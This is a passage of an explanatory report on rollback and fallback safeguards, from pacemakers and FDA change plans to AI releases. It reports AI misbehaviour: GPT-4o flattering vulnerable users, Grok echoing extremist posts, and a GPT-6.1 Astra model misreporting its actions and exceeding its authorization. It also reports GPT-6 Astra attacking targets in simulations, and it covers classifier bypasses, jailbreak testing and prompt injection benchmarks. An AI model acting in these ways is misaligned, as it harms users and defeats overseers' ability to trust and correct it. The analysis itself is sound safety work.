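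The preset rate can also be wrong. A patient may need much more insulin during an infection and much less after exercise. Suppose the preset rate is 1.0 unit per hour, but the patient has taken up running, so the algorithm has been delivering 0.7. If the sensor fails at midnight and the pump reverts to the preset rate, it will have delivered 1.8 units too many by six in the morning. If one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, the excess will eventually lower it by 72, enough to take a normal reading of 120 down to 48. Doctors consider anything below 70 low, and a severe low can cause a seizure.

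A good algorithm makes this more likely, because it compensates for a preset rate that no longer fits. The patient's readings look fine, so nobody has a reason to correct the setting until the algorithm stops. Insulet's Omnipod 5 reduces the danger by using the lower of the preset rate and the rate it has learned, because too little insulin usually does harm more slowly than too much. Doctors could also regularly compare the preset rate with what the algorithm has been delivering.

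### Approving changes in advance

A company normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before it significantly changes a medical device. This is a heavy burden if the device uses a machine-learning model that the company wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device, so that the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA finalized its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025, under the title *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*.

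A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends, and whether they will apply to every device or only to those at some sites. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes combined. For example, a plan for software that finds lung nodules on scans might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner. It could not allow retraining the software to detect heart disease, because changes must stay within the device's intended use.

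The maker must set the tests and pass marks before it has a new model to defend, and must keep the test data separate from the training data. If an update falls short of the pass marks, the maker does not release it. The impact assessment also compares the modified device with the version without any of the planned changes. This comparison helps guard against the slow drift across versions that Lonkar calculated.

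These safeguards mostly act before release. For faults that appear later, the 2022 law lets the FDA require a plan to include notification if the device does not work as intended. Rolling back is also fairly easy legally, at least for devices that reached the market by the FDA's most common route. Under separate 2017 FDA guidance, their makers usually need no new submission for a software change that only returns a device to its most recently cleared specification. But the maker still has to keep the old version installable and able to read the newer data. The plan's update procedures are a sensible place to commit to both.

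The procedures should also allow for keeping a faulty update. In September 2025, Boston Scientific strongly recommended installing its new Accolade software on every pacemaker in the family, although two faults in it were already known. One fault needlessly shut off the wireless link, and the other left part of the old danger in place. The previous firmware had neither fault, but it did not protect against entering Safety Mode at home.

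## Going back to the last version that worked

Developers may change a chatbot every few weeks, whereas a pacemaker rarely receives new firmware. When a change to a chatbot goes wrong, developers usually restore the previous version. This takes much less preparation than the other fallbacks because the previous version was already running the service before the change. Nobody has to prove a controller safe, map a recoverable region or decide which functions a patient cannot live without.

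### The case for rolling back first

Rolling back restores a version that has already handled real users, whom no test fully imitates. Undoing the latest change will also probably fix a fault before anyone knows its cause. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in the company's guide to running reliable services, reports that new programs and changed settings trigger most of Google's incidents. Rolling back also requires no formal definition of safety. An operator only has to see that the new version is worse than the old one, whereas a Simplex designer must write each limit as an inequality, which nobody can do for tact or honesty.

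At Google, the team responsible for a suspect release rolls it back before investigating. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, explains that colleagues don't treat a request to roll back as an attack on whoever wrote the code. The alternative is to roll forward, which means keeping the new version and adding a small patch. Hilton advises against this for any bug that users can see. A developer who writes a patch under pressure from a manager will almost certainly make mistakes, and hurried patches at Google have often missed the original problem or made things worse. Even a patch that works may expose other bugs, because it creates another version that has skipped the usual tests.

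This policy depends on rollbacks being easy and low-risk. Hilton suggests that a team that hasn't rolled back for a few weeks should do so deliberately while the new version is working well, then restore the new version. If the exercise fails, the team can fix the process without rushing.

Changes to stored data need more planning, as in the Amazon example where the old version could not read compressed files. Hilton's solution is to add a release in between. Suppose an AI agent will start storing its memory in a new format. The developer first releases a version that can read the new format but is otherwise identical to the old one, then a version that writes it. If the second release goes wrong, the first can take over and read everything. Another team can cause the same trouble by rolling back its service without warning. A cautious team therefore waits until a service it depends on is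 one version past the one it needs, so that rolling back one version does no damage.

### From a saved version to a switch back

Operators need a fixed record of what was running. Google wants the same source code to produce the same program every time, so that engineers can rebuild an old version. AI developers can't count on this for a model's weights, since repeating a training run is expensive and may not give the same result. They have to save the weights, along with the prompt, settings and serving code used with them.

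The next step is to test an update before most users receive it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that ChatGPT updates went through at the time. Automated evaluations scored each candidate on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff also talked with it in sessions they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block launches. A promising candidate then went into an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users at the same time and compares the results.

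A canary release similarly gives the new version to a small group and uses everyone else as the control. In Google's example, the new version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. That 1% may look like ordinary noise, so engineers have to count errors separately for each version. Software can then pause the release and roll it back as soon as the new version does much worse than the control.

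The canary has to run long enough, and at busy enough hours, to receive a representative sample of requests. Google recommends running one canary at a time and judging it by no more than a dozen metrics, since operators learn to ignore a process that raises too many false alarms. It also warns against switching everyone over and comparing the service before and after, because people may use it differently at the weekend.

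Some faults affect very few requests, such as a bug Hilton mentions affecting only users with an apostrophe in their name. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000, a canary needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance that the fault will occur at least once. A large AI company can easily reach that number. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and if 1% of them had each held one conversation with a new version, such a fault would have occurred about 500 times in a week. Recognizing the fault is harder, because a dangerous answer doesn't produce an error code the way a failed web request does.

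A version that passes goes to more and more users. Staged release may also limit misuse. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days. It restricted the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. A release like this can also reveal faults, but hand-picked organizations are not a representative sample of ChatGPT's users.

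If the new version fails, the operator moves traffic back to the old one. In blue/green deployment, the old version stays loaded on a second set of machines, so the operator can switch back with one change to the routing. Google objects that this needs twice the resources, which is a serious expense for a large AI model. If the operator has given the old version's machines to the new one, it must load the old version again, a few machines at a time, while users keep arriving.

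### Fixed snapshots and moving aliases

Many companies build products on an AI developer's model, and a change to that model can alter their products overnight. They can protect themselves by requesting a snapshot, a fixed version that usually has a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is a name without a date, such as gpt-4o, that the developer can point to a newer snapshot at any time. A company that uses the alias gets improvements automatically, along with any faults. According to older OpenAI documentation, each response includes the name of the version that produced it, so the customer can at least find out when the alias moved.

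Customers who use a snapshot, or "pin" the version, can run their own canary and rollback. They can try a new snapshot on a few of their users and, if they dislike the results, change one line of their settings back. OpenAI's *Backward compatibility* recommends that customers pin versions and run their own evaluations. It counts changes in behaviour between snapshots as backward compatible, even though the same prompt may work differently afterwards. The compatibility promise therefore covers how a customer's software communicates with the model, and customers have to check the answers themselves.

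Not every model has a pinned version. The alias chatgpt-4o-latest pointed to whichever version of GPT-4o was running in ChatGPT, and OpenAI offered no snapshots of it. A business that relied on it in April 2025 would presumably have received that month's faulty update and then had to wait for OpenAI to undo it. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, researchers later asked for a dated snapshot of the chat version of GPT-5, so that the behaviour of a model used in published research would not change. They didn't mind if OpenAI kept its built-in system prompt secret, as long as the prompt stayed the same.

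OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists dates on which old model snapshots shut down, so a customer cannot keep using one forever. Pinning a snapshot also keeps only the model the same, while the customer's documents, tools and users can still change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known rollback concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own good. The company had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, developers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model and tested that.

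Part of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably increased the sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to having put too much weight on short-term feedback.

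The automated evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it was not on the testers' list of things to look for, and none of the company's release tests measured it. Managers had to weigh the good results against a few testers' unease, and they launched the update. OpenAI later said that launching it was "the wrong call".

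The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures in such tests, and the same kind of signal had pushed the model towards flattery. A car has the same weakness if its safety monitor uses the main system's own obstacle detector.

The release and its reversal took less than a week:

| Date (2025) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
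| Thursday, April 24 | Began the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | Watched early usage and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was not acceptable |
| Late Sunday night | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | Published its detailed account |

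Complaints had spread quickly in the meantime. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the users' reports. In one, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. In another, ChatGPT was insisting by the end of an hour's conversation that the user was a divine messenger.

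By Friday everyone had the new version, and the first two days of monitoring fell on a weekend. If OpenAI had paused the rollout at 5% of users over that weekend, a twentieth as many people would have received such answers. The fault might have taken longer to find because there would have been fewer public complaints, but the company would still have had a control group.

The prompt change on Sunday night was a small roll-forward, the kind of hurried patch that Hilton warns against. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes it as a temporary fix. It was reasonable because OpenAI could change a few lines of text much faster than it could replace a model across its whole service. But a new prompt on new weights is a combination that has had little testing. OpenAI replaced the weights the next day. It said the full rollback took a day because it had to keep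 the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI promised to change its release process. Problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the metrics looked good. Release tests would include sycophancy evaluations. Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, and OpenAI would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. OpenAI's 2026 ChatGPT release notes are some public evidence that it kept the last promise, since they include fairly small updates, such as one to GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28. The other promises are harder to check from outside. Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

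### Grok's old instructions

In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to undo a change to the version of its chatbot Grok that answers posts on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the company's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code that prepares Grok's input added instructions that the company had retired. They included lines about not being afraid to offend people and matching the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok began to echo extremist posts, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

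xAI's staff noticed the next morning and experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. That afternoon, after 16 hours, they switched Grok's replies on X off altogether. They then deleted the old instructions, restructured the surrounding code and tested the result, partly by simulating the conversations that had gone wrong, before Grok returned. Replaying known failures like this is a cheap test of any version that an operator plans to bring back. The underlying model had not changed, so restoring old weights would have achieved nothing.

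By xAI's account, the fault was a sort of accidental rollback, because the update restored instructions that its staff had once written for use to a system that had since changed. Other changes may also have contributed. Saeedy (2025), in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, reports from public logs that xAI added a line about politically incorrect claims to Grok's prompt on July 6 and removed it on the night of July 8.

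Those logs exist because xAI publishes Grok's prompts, which helps outsiders find faults and work out when they were introduced. In February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), users spotted an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a single employee and said the company had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

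Deleting the old instructions in July did not delete what Grok had already written. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), users later asked Grok 4, a newer model, for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, found the viral posts about the incident and answered "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompt again to prevent this.

### Keeping GPT-6 Astra

The easiest rollback is to keep the current version and not release the new one. No traffic has to be moved, no users have encountered the fault, and the current version can still read all of its data. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was meant to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, but did worse than its predecessor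 in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorized, and the other tested whether it reported its actions truthfully.

Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, gives more detail from a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. But it was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. If that is right, training a model to be more persistent may easily make it overstep its instructions, and developers can expect these regressions to recur.

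Both faults are particularly bad in a system that might need rolling back. If an agent misreports its actions, people will find it harder to notice that something has gone wrong and work out what to repair. An agent that acts without permission also has more chances to do something that a rollback can't reverse.

Keeping the old version can still hurt a company commercially. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) notes that news of the decision came the day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson praises the decision but argues that it should not be left to a private company, since a competitor under the same pressure might choose differently. The scrapped version may also return in another form, because OpenAI intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on the faults.

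OpenAI's decision left GPT-6 Astra in service, and the evidence about that model was mixed. OpenAI's safety overview describes it as much less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. It is also better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. But OpenAI was still investigating findings that could make the model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring it.

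On the day the cancellation became public, the UK's AI Security Institute released a less favourable report. As Jackson recounts, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. The model often seemed aware it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. However, it also attacked targets that it described as real in its reasoning.

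Despite these findings, OpenAI had good reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse on two things that matter. But a regression test only compares the candidate with the current version. If the test shows that the candidate is worse, the current version stays in service by default, whatever its own faults.

### Tolerated, not shown to be safe

The main weakness of rollback is that people may have tolerated the earlier version without showing that it was safe. OpenAI returned to a version of GPT-4o that it had also released without testing it for sycophancy, although its staff had been worrying about the problem for a while. OpenAI described this version's responses only as "more balanced," which compares them with the faulty update. Georgetown Law points out that sycophancy was common across the industry before that update and remained so after the rollback. It also cites the Stanford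 researcher Sanmi Koyejo, who thought a full solution would need more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

Time in service is strong evidence about faults that people notice and report. If an agent completes a million sessions and nobody reports lost data, we can be 95% confident that reported losses occur in fewer than about three sessions per million, as long as conditions stay the same. But if users report only one loss in a hundred, the true rate could be as high as 300 per million. People may report flattery far less often, because many of them enjoy it. The earlier version of GPT-4o had served hundreds of millions of people, but that revealed little about how often it flattered them.

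In an emergency, it is reasonable to roll back to a version that isn't safe, as long as it is better than the one it replaces. This justified OpenAI's decision on April 28. The argument is less convincing when the old version also has a serious fault, as with pacemaker firmware that lacks a security fix. It also fails when the fault is older than the last update. An operator who discovers that an agent has been leaking customers' data for a year may have no stored version without the leak.

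Operators can find this out before an emergency by running each new test prompted by a fault on the stored versions as well as on the next candidate. For OpenAI, that would have meant running its new sycophancy evaluations on the GPT-4o version it had just restored and publishing the score. If a stored version fails, operators know not to rely on it for that problem. If it passes, they can cite the result as further evidence that it is a known safe configuration.

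## Handing requests to an older model, and withdrawing a model

A rollback takes the new version away from everyone, including the users it was serving well. Some AI developers instead keep a strong model available and send only the risky requests to a weaker model that they know better. They reason that most of the strong model's added danger lies in a few subjects, such as computer attacks and biological weapons, so only those need a fallback. A user who triggers the switch gets a weaker answer, which is usually more useful than a refusal.

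The main example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as its fallback. In its launch post, Anthropic described Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had made generally available. Anthropic released the same model with some safeguards lifted, as Mythos 5, only to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies.

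### How a request changes hands

Safety classifiers separate from Fable 5 check every request. At launch they looked for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains what happens next:

1. The classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so text that the user did not write can also trigger a switch.
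2. If they flag something, they stop Fable 5, sometimes partway through an answer.
3. An Opus model receives the blocked request and answers it in the same conversation.
4. A notice tells the user about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
5. Opus handles the rest of the conversation unless the user selects Fable 5 again.

Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Companies that use Fable 5 through the API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, a flagged request returns a refusal that the API marks as a successful response. A program that checks only for errors could therefore treat the refusal as an answer.

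Whether users see a notice also depends on the product through which they use the model. According to a reply in the forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, the code editor Cursor kept showing a request as Fable 5 after Opus 4.8 had taken over, and users could see the change only in their usage or billing records.

### The safety margin and its cost

Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers to flag many requests that it knew were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains this safety margin by placing requests on a scale from clearly benign to clearly harmful. Building a chain of software exploits is clearly harmful, while looking for security holes falls in the ambiguous middle because both attackers and defenders do it. A classifier with no margin would start blocking at the ambiguous requests, but Fable 5's classifiers start well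 before that, with a much larger margin than in any of Anthropic's earlier launches.

A wide margin helps in two ways. A harmful request gets through only if the classifier misjudges it badly, and someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material that was probably harmless anyway. The designers of the braking car in the Simplex example can calculate its margin with a formula, but no formula exists for the distance between a harmless request and a harmful one, so Anthropic has to set its margin by judgement and testing.

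The margin causes false alarms for users. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions, but the rate probably varies widely between users. A novelist may never see a switch, while Anthropic tells people who do security work to expect high fallback rates and advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research.

The safety margin was especially wide in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Good and bad purposes are hard to tell apart in biology. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic decided that a crude classifier was better than holding the model back for weeks or months while it built a precise one.

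Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. The August 7 update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms and lab results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research. If it does, most of the earlier biology fallbacks were false alarms.

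### How often tests triggered the fallback

*The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), collects fallback rates that Anthropic published in September with Fable 5.1, the next version. The rates come from tests in which an automated attacker tries to make the model misbehave. The security company Gray Swan built some of these tests.

| Test | Model | Share handed to a weaker model |
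|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark | Fable 5.1 | 23% overall, about half in coding tasks |
| A stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 64% |
| Gray Swan's coding attacker | Fable 5.1 | 95% |
| Gray Swan's coding attacker | Fable 5 | 99% |
| Gray Swan's coding attacker | Opus 5 | 57% |

These rates are far above the 5% of ordinary sessions, but the requests were attacks, which the classifiers were supposed to react to. The high rates also mean that testing "Fable 5" against the coding attacker almost entirely tested its fallback.

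Benchmarks without an attacker are a better measure of how safeguards affect ordinary users. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, formal proofs and the performance of graphics chips. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although the two have the same weights. In a footnote, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cybersecurity safeguards intervened. paddo therefore treats the 5.1-point gap as the amount by which the safeguards lower performance on work unrelated to cybersecurity.

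Users probably lose less than the gap between the scores. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance may account for part of the gap. The footnote also refers to "earlier, less precise" safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the released version raises 60% fewer false alarms on cybersecurity. On two other benchmarks, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for every task where the safeguards intervened, whereas a user would usually have received an answer from Opus.

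Users can also mistake a fallback for a fault in the model. When Fable 5 returned in July after the suspension described below, many users thought it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, BridgeBench, an outside benchmark group, found within a day that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anyone who tests such a system needs to record which model gave each answer.

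### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which would make the model less effective at certain work without switching to another model or notifying the user. It applied to people using Fable 5 to develop other advanced language models, for example by building the infrastructure for large training runs. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the description of this safeguard in the model's system card, the safety report that Anthropic publishes with each release. To reduce the model's effectiveness, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal signals as it ran, or retrain a small number of its weights.

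Anthropic dropped this policy within two days of the launch, after an outcry. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, with very few false alarms, and the company could release it sooner. Anthropic called choosing the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff", apologized, and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of restrictions entirely.

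Attackers do learn from every visible block, so Anthropic's argument for secrecy has some merit. But when a safeguard is hidden, users can't tell a deliberate restriction from a fault. A researcher could publish results about a model that the developer had secretly weakened, and a company could spend days looking for a bug in its own code. An operator who sees worse answers might also roll back to an older version when nothing was broken.

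### Which models work this way now

By October 2026, Anthropic was using the design on four models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* covers Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, whose arrangements differ somewhat from those of the Fable models.

| Subject of the request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
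| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| Developing advanced language models | An Opus model | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| Distillation | An Opus model | Blocked | Blocked |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes a newer pair of models that again differ only in their safeguards, with strong cybersecurity and biology protections on Fable 5.2.

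A fallback model can be newer than the model it replaces. Opus 5 came out after Fable 5, yet it now answers Fable 5's blocked biology requests. Anthropic chose it because it is less capable in biology and so less useful to an attacker. The choice does not rest on a longer record in service, which is the usual argument for going back to an old version.

OpenAI used a similar design before Fable 5 existed. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, April 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding tool Codex reroutes requests that look like suspicious cyber activity to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. The user sees a notice, and the API's logs record which model answered. OpenAI may reroute all requests from a repeatedly flagged account until the user verifies their identity or purpose through its Trusted Access programme, or the restriction expires. Vaughan also cites dozens of reported false alarms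 during legitimate development work.

OpenAI does not always substitute another model. In an example OpenAI published for GPT-5.5, a user who requests a working demonstration of a known security hole receives only a notice that the chat has been flagged and a suggestion to rephrase.

### Compared with Simplex

This design resembles the Simplex architecture, with Fable 5 as the advanced controller, the classifiers as the decision module and Opus 4.8 as the baseline controller. But nobody has formally verified the classifiers or Opus 4.8.

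A Simplex decision module calculates whether the baseline controller could still recover, whereas the classifiers recognize patterns learned from examples. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes how these classifiers handle cybersecurity in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). It passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, and the system combines the results from both to decide whether to block the conversation.

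This arrangement has two weaknesses that Simplex designers try to avoid. Any request the probe misses never reaches the second stage. The probe also relies on the internals of the model it checks, whereas the safety components in Simplex must not rely on the advanced controller.

The evidence for the classifiers comes from people trying to defeat them. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. For Fable 5.1, the testing company Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. These are good results, but determined attackers have much more time to find ways to deceive the classifiers, and Anthropic thinks complete robustness is probably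 impossible.

A more basic difference is that a baseline controller is safe because it is good at keeping the machine out of danger, while Opus 4.8 is safer than Fable 5 on flagged subjects mainly because it is worse at them. The classifiers fired consistently on all of Anthropic's cyber capability evaluations, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Anthropic concludes that releasing Fable 5.1 gives attackers nothing that Opus 4.8 did not already give them. This conclusion is about added risk, so it would hold even if Opus 4.8 were itself too dangerous to have on the market.

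A weaker model can also show worse judgement. Anthropic ran about 720 simulated scenarios with the fallbacks switched on and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures, because the fallback models were less well aligned, though also less able to help with anything harmful. In the test with the stronger attacker, according to paddo, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through an answer from the fallback model, and none came through the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself. paddo concludes that the safety mechanism is the weakest part of the system. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fallback model, because the classifiers had sent it the most suspicious requests, but a hijacked agent is a problem for the customer whichever model was running it.

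A Simplex safety proof still holds when engineers replace the advanced controller. But when a developer that relies on classifiers moves to a more capable main model, each harmful request the classifiers miss becomes more dangerous, so the developer has to reconsider their safety margin. Opus 5.5, for example, needed biology classifiers like Fable 5's because it was more capable in biology than Opus 5.

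The classifiers also detect only dangerous subjects, so they would not trigger if an update made Fable 5 careless with files during ordinary office work. The operator would still need to roll back or withdraw the model for a fault like that.

### The suspension of June 12

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 entirely three days after launching it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that an export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The directive suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first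 known US use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so Opus 4.8, which had been the fallback for a few subjects, could take over all of Fable 5's work. Anthropic did not explain in either of its two posts on the suspension what happened to sessions that were already running or to API requests that still named Fable 5. Customers can't count on the automatic fallback when a model is withdrawn, because Anthropic designed it for requests that a classifier blocks, and it is off by default on the API. A business that depends on one model should therefore set up its own software to try another if that model becomes unavailable.

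The disruption was limited because Fable 5 was so new that most customers could return to whatever they had used the week before. If this had happened a year later, many would have built their prompts and tools around it and would have had no recent alternative.

Anthropic, an interested party, is the main source for the government's reasons. It said the letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern, and that officials had so far given only verbal evidence. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and later said this information came from a report by researchers at Amazon. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) adds that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

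Anthropic complied but disagreed. It described the bypass as narrow and the security holes it revealed as minor and already known. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same holes. It argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people for such a reason would essentially halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to every developer. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts.

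The government's speed is defensible. On the first day, officials could not be sure that the bypass was as limited as Anthropic believed, and Google's engineers also roll back a suspect release before they investigate it. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, so it cannot rule out that someone else would have got further by the same method.

The form of the order is harder to defend. Americans can misuse a faulty safeguard as easily as foreigners can, so a ban based on nationality did not match the reported problem. If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension also did little to prevent the reported behaviour, because Opus 4.8 could produce it too and remained on sale.

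### The terms of return

On June 26 the government approved returning Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, which are much easier to vet than the general public. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. It also produces more false alarms, and the company warned that routine coding and debugging would trigger the fallback more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

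Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners earlier access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would quickly notify the government of serious bypasses and provide computing power and staff for joint research. The company describes these as its own commitments, which partly continue earlier work, and does not say that any of them was a condition for lifting the controls.

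Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft scale rates a bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. But the proposal does not specify how high a bypass must score before a developer should withdraw a model, and Anthropic and the government had disagreed in June about that threshold.

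## Does a safe state always exist?

Every fallback described so far assumes that there is a safe state to revert to. The braking car can stop, a spacecraft can coast, and a pacemaker can keep up a steady beat. Designers disagree about how often this assumption holds. Its most public test has been in self-driving cars, where, surprisingly, stopping is not always safe.

### What a minimal risk condition promises

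The main standard for driving automation, SAE International's *J3016* (2021), defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At the standard's Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over and, if necessary, bring the car to that condition. At Level 4, the system must do this itself. It may stop the car in its lane, pull off the road or drive back to the depot.

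The right fallback depends on the situation. Connected Automated Driving's European glossary entry on *minimal risk condition* suggests that a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged front lidar might stop immediately.

A minimal risk condition doesn't have to minimize risk. The British standards body, BSI, required a minimized likelihood of collision in its January 2020 definition, but since June of that year has required only a reduced risk (*Minimal risk condition*, 2023). The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for years to add a minimum safety standard to the SAE definition (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). Without one, a car parked across the exit of a fire station could qualify, since it is stable, stopped and unlikely to crash.

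### The Cruise collision

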